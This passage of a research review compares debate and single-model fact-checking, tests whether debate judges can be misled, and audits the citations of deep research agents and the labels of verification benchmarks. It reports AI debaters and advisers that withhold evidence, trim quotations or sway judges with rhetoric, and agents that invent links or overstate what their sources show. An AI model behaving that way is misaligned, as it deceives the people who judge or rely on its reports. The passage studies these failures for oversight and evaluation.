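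Debate can also be designed to preserve minority answers. Nguyen and colleagues used a filter to keep the answers that disagreed most with each other and with the majority. Averaged over six benchmarks, again without retrieval, this beat a majority vote by one to six points for each of four small models. The filter and the extra rounds add model calls, so it isn't clear that the method would still win with equal computation.

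### What if the evidence is noisy, or the debaters can search?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a more general argument against dividing work between models. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single model can read, and *M* the messages that several models write after reading it. Since the messages are made from *C*, they can't contain more information about the answer:

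$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

This is the data processing inequality from information theory, which guarantees an advantage only to a model that uses all the information in what it reads. A model that handles long or messy text poorly might do better with someone else's notes.

They tested this on multi-step questions, also without retrieval, giving one model and five multi-agent designs the same limit on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single model averaged 41.8% and debate 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single model averaged 42.6% and debate 42.0%, although debate used far more of its allowance than the single model did. Debate was clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

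A program corrupted the models' written reasoning by replacing some of the words with a blank marker or with random words. The single model still did better with 30% of the words replaced, but a multi-agent design did better with 70% replaced. This is weak evidence that debate helps when retrieved documents are unreliable, because the winning design was a chain of models each doing one step, not a debate, and the program didn't corrupt any source documents. When the program inserted irrelevant sentences instead, which is closer to what a bad search does, the single model stayed ahead.

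A better argument for debate is that all these tests fix the information in advance, so they can't detect gains from searching. If a debater can search, its messages may contain facts that were not in *C*, and the inequality no longer applies. But a single model can search too, so a fair test would allow it as many searches as the debaters.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* includes an earlier comparison that comes closer to this. The Tribunal could search archived web pages for more evidence, and the same 9B model filled every role. On one set of 100 AVeriTeC claims, the Tribunal was right on 47, a single verifier on 50, and a vote of eight on 48. The single verifier was still right on 50 when it searched once more and gave a second verdict. On another 100 claims, the Tribunal was right on 36 and the single verifier on 39. The Tribunal used more than 20 times as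 many tokens as the single verifier, and 8 to 11 of every 100 hearings failed to finish.

These differences could easily be due to chance, and the model read web pages so poorly that always answering "refuted" would have scored 66 and 60. A stronger model might use the extra searches better. On the second set, using the Tribunal's verdicts only to correct the single verifier raised its score from 39 to 42.

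## Can the judge of a debate be persuaded of something false?

A debater wins when the judge picks its side, whether or not that side is right. The case for debate assumes that a false position is harder to defend, so the winner will usually be right. How often the winner is right depends partly on what the judge can see. If the debate is about how many fires Acme's heaters caused and the judge has the fire service's report, a debater gains little by misstating the figure. A judge that sees only the arguments can't tell a true figure from an invented one unless somebody can prove which is in the report.

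### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a judge with almost no information of its own. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, and each had one right answer and one plausible wrong one. A debate went as follows:

1. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story, and each received one of the two answers to defend.
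2. In each of three rounds, both wrote an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. The program generated 16 drafts of every argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive.
3. The debaters could mark passages as quotations. A program searched the story for the exact words and labelled each quotation verified or unverified.
4. A judge who had never seen the story read the debate and chose an answer, with instructions to trust only verified quotations.

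For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, a model that argued for one answer and took questions. That answer was wrong half the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | at least 89% (estimated) | 92.5% |

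The human figures for advisers and debates come from 21 people judging 47 questions. The models are now old, so the table is mainly of historical interest. The experiment also varied how persuasive the debaters were. In this setting, more persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill, while a more persuasive single adviser, who had no opponent, made it less accurate.

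### What a matching quotation proves

A match proves only that the words are in the source. Suppose the fire service's report contains the sentence "Early claims that Acme's heaters caused 40 fires were wrong." A debater can quote "Acme's heaters caused 40 fires", and the program will mark the quotation as verified. A genuine quotation may also be a lie told by a character in a story. And if the debater leaves out a correction two pages later, a search for matching words won't detect the omission.

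The opponent is supposed to supply what is missing, but it often didn't. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every debate in which human judges chose the wrong answer, which was 12% of debates. In 67% of these, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations poorly, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. (One error could have several causes.) Judges with a single adviser were wrong 22% of the time, and in 74% of those cases they failed to get the key evidence from an adviser that was withholding it.

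The model judge was more accurate when it saw only quotations than when it saw both quotations and arguments. It did worst with arguments alone, since a debater could then invent a different story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) take this as a sign that checking the quotations contributed more than arguing about them. But the check only helps if the judge pays attention to it, and model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions.

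### Weaker models as judges

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. All four judges were most accurate when they read the article themselves. Debate was next best for three of them, while the weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than with no help.

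Five other tasks, including maths, logic and science questions, hid no text from the judge. On these tasks, weaker judges did only slightly better with debate than when answering alone, or no better. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged a debate between copies of itself than when it answered directly. Most claim checkers resemble these tasks more than the story experiment, because the verifier already has all the retrieved passages.

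Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. Debate's lead also depends on the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate led a single adviser by 0.140 in macro-F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the judge had 35 billion parameters. With a 122-billion-parameter judge and a simpler prompt, the lead was 0.019, which could be due to chance.

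A more realistic adviser would argue for the answer it believes. Kenton and colleagues simulated this by selecting the cases in which Gemini had been assigned the answer it would have chosen. Its choice was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the task type. Judges with a single adviser tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall with the single adviser, because it was usually right. Debate is therefore most valuable when a confident wrong answer would do much more harm than a rejected right one.

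A judge can also fail to use the decisive objection after a debater raises it. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other 12 were questions about common misconceptions. Six of these were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer had persuaded the judge to accept a reading that supported its answer.

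### What the judge already believes

People already have opinions about disputed claims, and a debater can exploit those opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims from Check-COVID, the dataset on which PROClaim was later tested. In each session, a judge gave an answer, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and then answered again. The models had reference sources to cite, and the judges could ask questions. As in the earlier studies, the adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 adviser sessions.

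| Judges | Debate, before → after | Single adviser, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were about 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with one adviser. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that this lead was larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, which could be chance). Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, so the difference between the groups comes from the adviser, who made the mainstream group less accurate.

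Prior views also made little difference at the start, when sceptics were only two to four points behind. The claims were specific, for instance that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and a general belief that masks work isn't enough to judge such a claim.

The single-adviser sessions measure persuasion most directly. Judges who started with the wrong answer changed sides in 75% of the 83 sessions where the adviser argued for the right one. Judges who started with the right answer changed sides in 51% of the 140 sessions where the adviser argued for the wrong one. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of all debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of all adviser sessions.

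Judges were overconfident in both conditions, though less so after a debate. Their Brier score was 0.231 for debates and 0.335 for advisers. This score averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and a judge who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

Debate also helped people in a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). The study ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A debate format that helps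 human readers may therefore not help an automated judge.

### Changing the style but not the facts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured the effect of style alone. Models debated who was guilty in four detective stories, using a fixed set of facts available to both sides. The team then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: repeating an early point to make it memorable, adding fallacies, adding jargon, or making the speech longer. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

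In a test with 369 people, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with an uncertainty interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant on its own. The average probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the team kept only speeches that had swayed at least one of six model judges. Even so, the rewriting did move verdicts, and both honest and dishonest debaters can use it.

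### ED2D and its readers

In a deployed system, the people who read the result may matter more than the judge. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Detection*, studied such readers using ED2D, a debate system that retrieves evidence from Wikipedia. One team of model agents argues that a claim is true, and another argues that it is false. A program looks up the people, things and relations named in the claim, and a model labels each retrieved passage as supporting, refuting or neutral before the teams use it. Model judges then score both sides on five criteria. The two scores on each criterion must add up to seven, which rules out a tie, so ED2D always calls the claim true or false.

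Han and colleagues tested ED2D on Snopes25, a set of 448 claims that editors at the fact-checking site Snopes investigated between January and June 2025. ED2D was right on 77.9% of them. The same debate without retrieval scored 74.1%, and GPT-4o scored 69.4% when it was given similar evidence and answered directly.

They then recruited 200 people. Half judged claims that ED2D had got right, and the other half judged claims it had got wrong. Within each half, 25 people saw only the claims, 25 saw ED2D's verdict with the full debate and its evidence, 25 saw the Snopes article, and 25 saw both. Everyone judged ten true and ten false claims, knew that some explanations might be unreliable AI output, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table shows how often they were right.

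| ED2D's verdict | Claims | Claim only | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | False | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Correct | True | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Mistaken | False | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| Mistaken | True | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

Correct verdicts from ED2D raised readers' accuracy by about 15 points on average, and mistaken ones lowered it by about 17. Han and colleagues describe ED2D's correct explanations as matching those of experts, although the Snopes articles scored five points higher on false claims and eight points higher on true ones. Having the losing side's arguments in front of them didn't protect readers from a mistaken verdict. When ED2D wrongly called a false claim true, readers also became more willing to share it.

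The last column matters for anyone who wants to add a debate to existing fact-checks. Compared with the Snopes article alone, adding ED2D gained readers about 3.0 points when it was right and cost them about 10.2 when it was wrong. At ED2D's own accuracy, the average effect would be

$$0.78 \times 3.0 - 0.22 \times 10.2 \approx 0.1 \text{ points}$$

The gain and the loss cancel out. For readers with no fact-check, the same calculation gives a gain of about 8 points. Both figures are rough because each condition had only 25 people. Both also depend on the assumption that ED2D has to give a verdict on every claim. If it could abstain on some of the 99 claims it got wrong, its readers would do better.

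People who had read ED2D's correct explanations later judged ten new claims without help and were right on 75.9%, compared with 66.9% for people who had read no explanations. Han and colleagues didn't run this follow-up with people who had seen the mistaken verdicts.

### Remedies

The best-supported safeguard is to let the judge read the sources. The model judge in the story experiment was right on 92.5% of questions with the full text and 76% with a debate, and all four of Kenton's judges did best with the article. A verifier that receives eight short passages has no reason to rely on somebody else's quotations from them. When the documents are too long to read, a program could show the judge the paragraph around each quotation. That would reveal that the sentence about Acme's heaters was trimmed, but it would miss a correction elsewhere in the report. Access to good evidence doesn't fully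 protect a judge, however, since ED2D's mistakes misled some people who also had the Snopes article.

Another option is to hide who proposed a piece of evidence and what it is supposed to show, as the Tribunal does with its auditor. There is only indirect evidence that this helps, because Pavlíček's team didn't test the same auditor with that information visible. In the closest result, from the story experiment, the judge did better with quotations alone. This suggests that removing the advocacy helps, but it doesn't show whether hiding the proposer's identity adds anything.

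Swapping the debaters' positions in the transcript addresses a narrower problem, which is that model judges often favour an answer because of its position. Khan and colleagues therefore had them judge each debate twice, once in each order, and found that GPT-4 Turbo could reverse its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. Kenton and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from using both orders and recommend randomising the order instead, which requires no second judgement. PROClaim's results varied too much between runs to show whether having the debaters exchange sides helps. Neither kind of swap corrects a preference for long arguments, so Khan and colleagues also imposed word limits.

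Pooling the verdicts of several judges improves accuracy more for people than for models. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six human verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Some of this gain may come from combining several debates rather than several readers. With a model judge, a majority vote of three raised accuracy by about four points, and further votes added nothing. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no type of panel significantly improved the accuracy of model judges, even as the number of judges grew.

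Letting judges discuss a case can make a panel worse. In panels of similar judges, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than judges who were wrong corrected theirs, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The opposite happened in diverse panels. *Jagged Judges* (2026) cites earlier research in which debating models gave in to one another and ended up less accurate than a single model. A developer who uses several model judges should therefore choose different models and collect their verdicts before they see each other's.

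## How well do the citations and checks hold up in systems people use?

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity now search the web and attach links to their answers. Most also have a deep research mode, in which a program called an agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Readers can check a sentence by following its link. Suppose the sentence is that Acme recalled 10,000 heaters in 2019 because they could catch fire. The citation can fail in four ways:

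1. The linked page doesn't exist.
2. The page exists but doesn't mention a recall.
3. The page supports a weaker statement, such as that Acme was considering a recall.
4. The page supports the whole sentence but is unreliable, such as a blog repeating a rumour.

A program can detect a missing page cheaply. The other failures require a judgement, which auditors usually leave to another language model.

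### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten commercial systems of 2024 and 2025. They called a link dead if it returned an error, and counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had never saved a copy. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% to 18.5% across the systems. Invented links made up 3.0% of all links from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search, 3.5% from OpenAI's deep research agent, 4.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and 13.3% from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent.

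Rao and colleagues describe the rates of invented links as lower bounds. The rates could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would count as invented.

A second test covered 168,021 links. The share of dead links was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On healthcare questions, Claude's rate was 17.4%. Reddit, which limits automated checks, supplied 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links. The team counted those links as live after spot checks. Counting them as dead would raise GPT-5.1's rate to 26.7%.

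Dead links are the easiest failure to fix. When models answering 435 questions could use a tool to test links and then replace the dead ones, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, but when researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, had the same tool but kept proposing links that had already been flagged.

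### Real pages that don't support the sentence

A working link to a page on the right subject is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from 14 models on 130 research questions. A program matched sentences to the links they cited and fetched the pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the right subject and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows results for eight of the models.

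| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

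Newer versions weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

The figures in the last column are probably too low. The program applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, though the link may have been meant for only some of them. The grader also failed sentences when the verdict was uncertain. A failure can therefore mean either that the page contradicts the sentence or that it leaves the fact out. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) labels these two cases separately.

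Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could call its tools. As the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of supported sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload, but an agent that searches more may also write more detailed sentences, which are harder to support. At most settings, the percentages for Opus could come from as few as 40 or 50 sentences, so its decline is less certain than GPT-5.4's.

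A bad citation can mean that the agent had a suitable page and cited another one, or that it had no suitable page. To tell these apart, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, checked every sentence against every source that the system listed. Let *Cᵢⱼ* be 1 if sentence *i* cites source *j*, and *Fᵢⱼ* be 1 if source *j* supports sentence *i*. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}}, \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum F_{ij}}$$

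If four of an answer's seven citations are correct, its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. If there are ten pairs in which a source supports a sentence, those same four citations give a thoroughness of 4/10, or 40%.

The audit tested nine public systems on 303 questions. The table shows results for six of them as of 27 August 2025. The middle columns cover all the questions, and the last column covers 168 questions on disputed public issues.

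| System | Relevant sentences that no listed source supports | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% (40.3% in the text) | 80.1% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

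GPT-5's citations were far more accurate in deep research mode than in ordinary search, so the accuracy measured in one mode doesn't describe the model as a whole.

The results for Perplexity and Copilot are hard to reconcile. An accurate citation supports its sentence, yet more than half of Perplexity's citations were accurate while almost none of its relevant sentences had support. Both results can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to sentences that the audit classed as irrelevant to the question. The grader's judgements of support also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on 100 checks).

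The questions about disputed issues are the closest these audits come to testing political claims. One asks why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. An answer counts as one-sided unless it contains statements both for and against. Some one-sidedness is natural when a question asks for only one side's reasons. But GPT-5's agent also gave a one-sided answer when the team reversed the question, so two users could receive cited reports with opposite conclusions. The measure doesn't show how often an assistant gives the wrong verdict on a political claim.

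### Medical answers

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and audited its AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes above the search results. They used a classifier to compare 12,175 cited statements with their sources. The classifier agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 checked statements, and it mostly erred by rejecting statements that the coders accepted. After correcting for these errors, the team estimates that the sources supported 56.7% of the cited statements. Of all statements, cited or not, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

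One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of the cited pages contained that advice. Overviews more often had no citations for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

The pages the overviews cited also scored lower than Google's top five search results on four of six credibility criteria. These criteria cover signs of care, such as a named author with credentials, but not accuracy. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the top five, and relied more on commercial health sites such as WebMD than on academic and government ones.

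GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews against checklists written by physicians, and the overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Some checklists named a specific inaccurate or harmful statement to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained it. Medical accuracy had no detectable relation to whether the sources supported the statements, although errors by the two automatic graders could have hidden a weak relation.

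These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 audit of seven models by Wu and colleagues, in which between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The share is higher for whole answers partly because one unsupported statement means the answer is not fully supported. On the harder research questions in *OpenBioRQ*, 20.2% of the real papers Qwen3.6 cited did not support the claim, compared with the 13.1% already mentioned for DeepSeek-V4.

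### Which part of the agent makes the mistake?

Deep research systems usually divide the work. Searchers summarise or quote the pages they retrieve, researchers write notes from this material, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Some add a planner to outline the report or a reporter to draft each chapter. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes through three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026.

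They started with sentences in the final report that needed a citation but didn't have one that supported them. They compared each sentence with the material the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had invented something, used an uncited note or dropped a citation, they attributed the mistake to the orchestrator. Otherwise, they repeated the test on the component that had supplied the material.

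They also sampled each component's output separately, using 20 research questions. The table shows how often each component made a mistake relative to its own input.

| Component | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, summary of one document | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher, summary of several documents | 62.0% | none | none |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
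| Reporter | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The systems made few mistakes when summarising one document but many when combining several. Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's.

AI-Q's researcher components made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but 84.7% of the mistakes in its final reports were traced to the orchestrator. This is partly because many of the researchers' notes never reach the report. The tracing method also works backwards from the report and stops at the first component with a mistake, so it attributes the mistake to the orchestrator even when the note the orchestrator used was also wrong.

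About 30% of the AI-Q orchestrator's mistakes were invented content, and the rest were citation errors. TrajectoryKit, which runs a small open model at every stage, made mostly the first kind of mistake, often by attributing a precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. Readers would treat the two kinds differently, since a sentence with a missing citation may still be true.

Telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.6% on a different set of 50 questions. Giving it short extracts from the sources instead of the researchers' notes raised the share to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

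### Claims that lose their qualifications

Judging whether a source only partly supports a claim is harder than detecting a missing page. For *GANDR* (2026), a system that writes legal answers, two law-trained annotators labelled 148 claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or cited to the wrong source. The system's automatic checker chose the same label only 45.8% of the time. It often agreed with the annotators that a claim had too little support but disagreed about what was wrong.

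*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies conclusions that are stronger than the evidence behind them. One agent's report stated that a training method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data, while its sources showed only that the method reduces it. Other reports turned a result from one setting into a general rule, or assumed that three techniques tested separately would work together.

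For each conclusion, one model collected supporting evidence from all the documents cited in the report, and another looked for limits and contradictions. A program grouped the evidence by topic, and a third model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially too strong. The table shows results for one of the four datasets, with 404 to 445 conclusions per system.

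| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These shares are more useful for comparing systems than as error rates, because a model told to look for limitations will find some for almost any conclusion. A human annotator who checked 73 conclusions agreed with 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more.

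One likely cause is that the agents rarely opened the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of its 496 cited pages and otherwise worked from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly fetched 34 of 1,458. The agents would often not have seen a qualification in the middle of an article.

Singha Roy and colleagues then had both models write the reports again, giving them the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. When the models had both the full text and the instructions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither change alone helped nearly as much. The new reports were longer, and at least in the published example, the new version kept the main conclusion without overstating it.

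### How accurate are expert labels?

Researchers usually trust an automatic grader because it agrees with human labels, which assumes the labels are right. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested this assumption on deep research reports. They recruited specialists with PhD-level training. Each specialist proposed six research questions in a field where they had published, agents wrote the reports, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

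The specialists labelled 40 claims per report. A quarter of the items they saw were hidden tests with known answers. About one in five of these tests was a narrow claim that its cited source clearly supported. The others were real sentences in which the team had planted an error, such as a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. The specialists knew about the tests and knew that they had to pass them to receive full payment.

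The specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden tests. They would have scored about 80% by calling every test claim unsupported, so they must have accepted at least about a quarter of the altered claims. Their accuracy on ordinary claims was probably higher. Excluding the altered sentences, only 27.0% of the claims in the final test set were unsupported, and accepting claims too readily causes fewer mistakes when most claims are supported.

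The team then revised the labels in a procedure called Audit-then-Score:

1. A verifier checks every claim and writes out its evidence and reasoning.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, a specialist compares its reasoning with the reasoning behind that label.
3. If the verifier's case is stronger, the specialist changes the label.
4. The team scores the verifier against the revised labels.

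Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 80.4% after one round, 85.3% after two and 90.9% after three, with a stronger verifier each time. In the first round, experts who had been wrong adopted a correct verdict from the verifier in four cases out of five, while experts who had been right switched to a wrong verdict in about one case out of six. When both were wrong, the error always remained. Some of the improvement may come simply from rechecking the disputed claims. The later rounds were fairly quick, since all three together took about a third of the experts' time.

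The verifier in the last two rounds was the team's own DeepFact-Eval. It keeps each sentence whole and reads the entire report for context, whereas SAFE and VeriScore judge short claims from search snippets. DeepFact-Eval writes several different queries, summarises the documents it finds, and then uses each document to answer follow-up questions about details the summary may have left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again.

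The next table shows results on the 621 test claims, with contradicted and inconclusive claims both counted as unsupported. Every verifier used GPT-4.1. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the team adapted to check claims.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims recognised | "Supported" verdicts that were right | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% | negligible |
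| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |

A verifier that called every claim supported would score about 60%, slightly more than the three cheap verifiers did. SAFE and VeriScore rejected most supported claims, presumably because no single snippet contained the evidence. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly every claim. DeepFact-Eval avoided both problems, but checking a 100-claim report one claim at a time would cost about $116.

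The comparison may favour DeepFact-Eval because, when its verdict differed from a label, a specialist reviewed the label and could change it to match. The labels were not revised in this way using verdicts from SAFE, VeriScore or FIRE. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels could gradually come to reflect the tendencies of the verifiers used to challenge them, and plan for experts to recheck the set after enough changes.

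On two older datasets, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, the team re-examined only the claims where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the original label. This raised its estimated accuracy by about 10 points on SciFact, to 94.7%, and by 11 points on Factcheck-Bench, to 93.0%. This kind of check can only raise the score, because it misses claims that both the verifier and the label get wrong.

### Errors in older benchmarks

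Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured the problem across 14 datasets, including HoVer, SciFact and the collection used to test MiniCheck. They removed statements that nobody could verify and those copied from the source, which left 1,749 items. Each item pairs a document with a statement labelled as supported or not supported.

Four language models checked every item, and at least one disagreed with the human label on about 40% of them. Further automatic checks of the models' reasoning left 344 items, which members of the team inspected. They judged that 117 labels were wrong and 159 items were ambiguous, together about 16% of the whole set. The models were wrong on the other 68.

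Many of the ambiguous items depend on what a reader may assume. In one, the verifier needs to know that "Red Devils" means Manchester United. In others, the verifier must decide whether "1000" is close enough to 1000.3. The inspectors' first judgements matched on only 52.4% of the items.

The team corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and rescored nine verifiers. The table shows macro-F1 and rank for the five that originally ranked highest.

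| Verifier | Original labels | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 70B, trained on R1's reasoning | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

A small specialised verifier appeared to beat o1 on the original labels but trailed it by about four points on the corrected set. How Seo and colleagues found the errors may explain part of this reversal. They looked for wrong labels only where large language models gave different answers, so any wrong label that matched the models' answers would remain. They left the four models used to select the items out of the ranking, but models like them may give the same answers and benefit from the corrections.

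The ranking also depends on the prompt. Adding nine worked examples improved 11 of the 12 language models tested, and o1 with these examples scored highest of all. A specialised verifier may therefore beat a language model that is given only instructions but lose to the same model when it is given a few examples.
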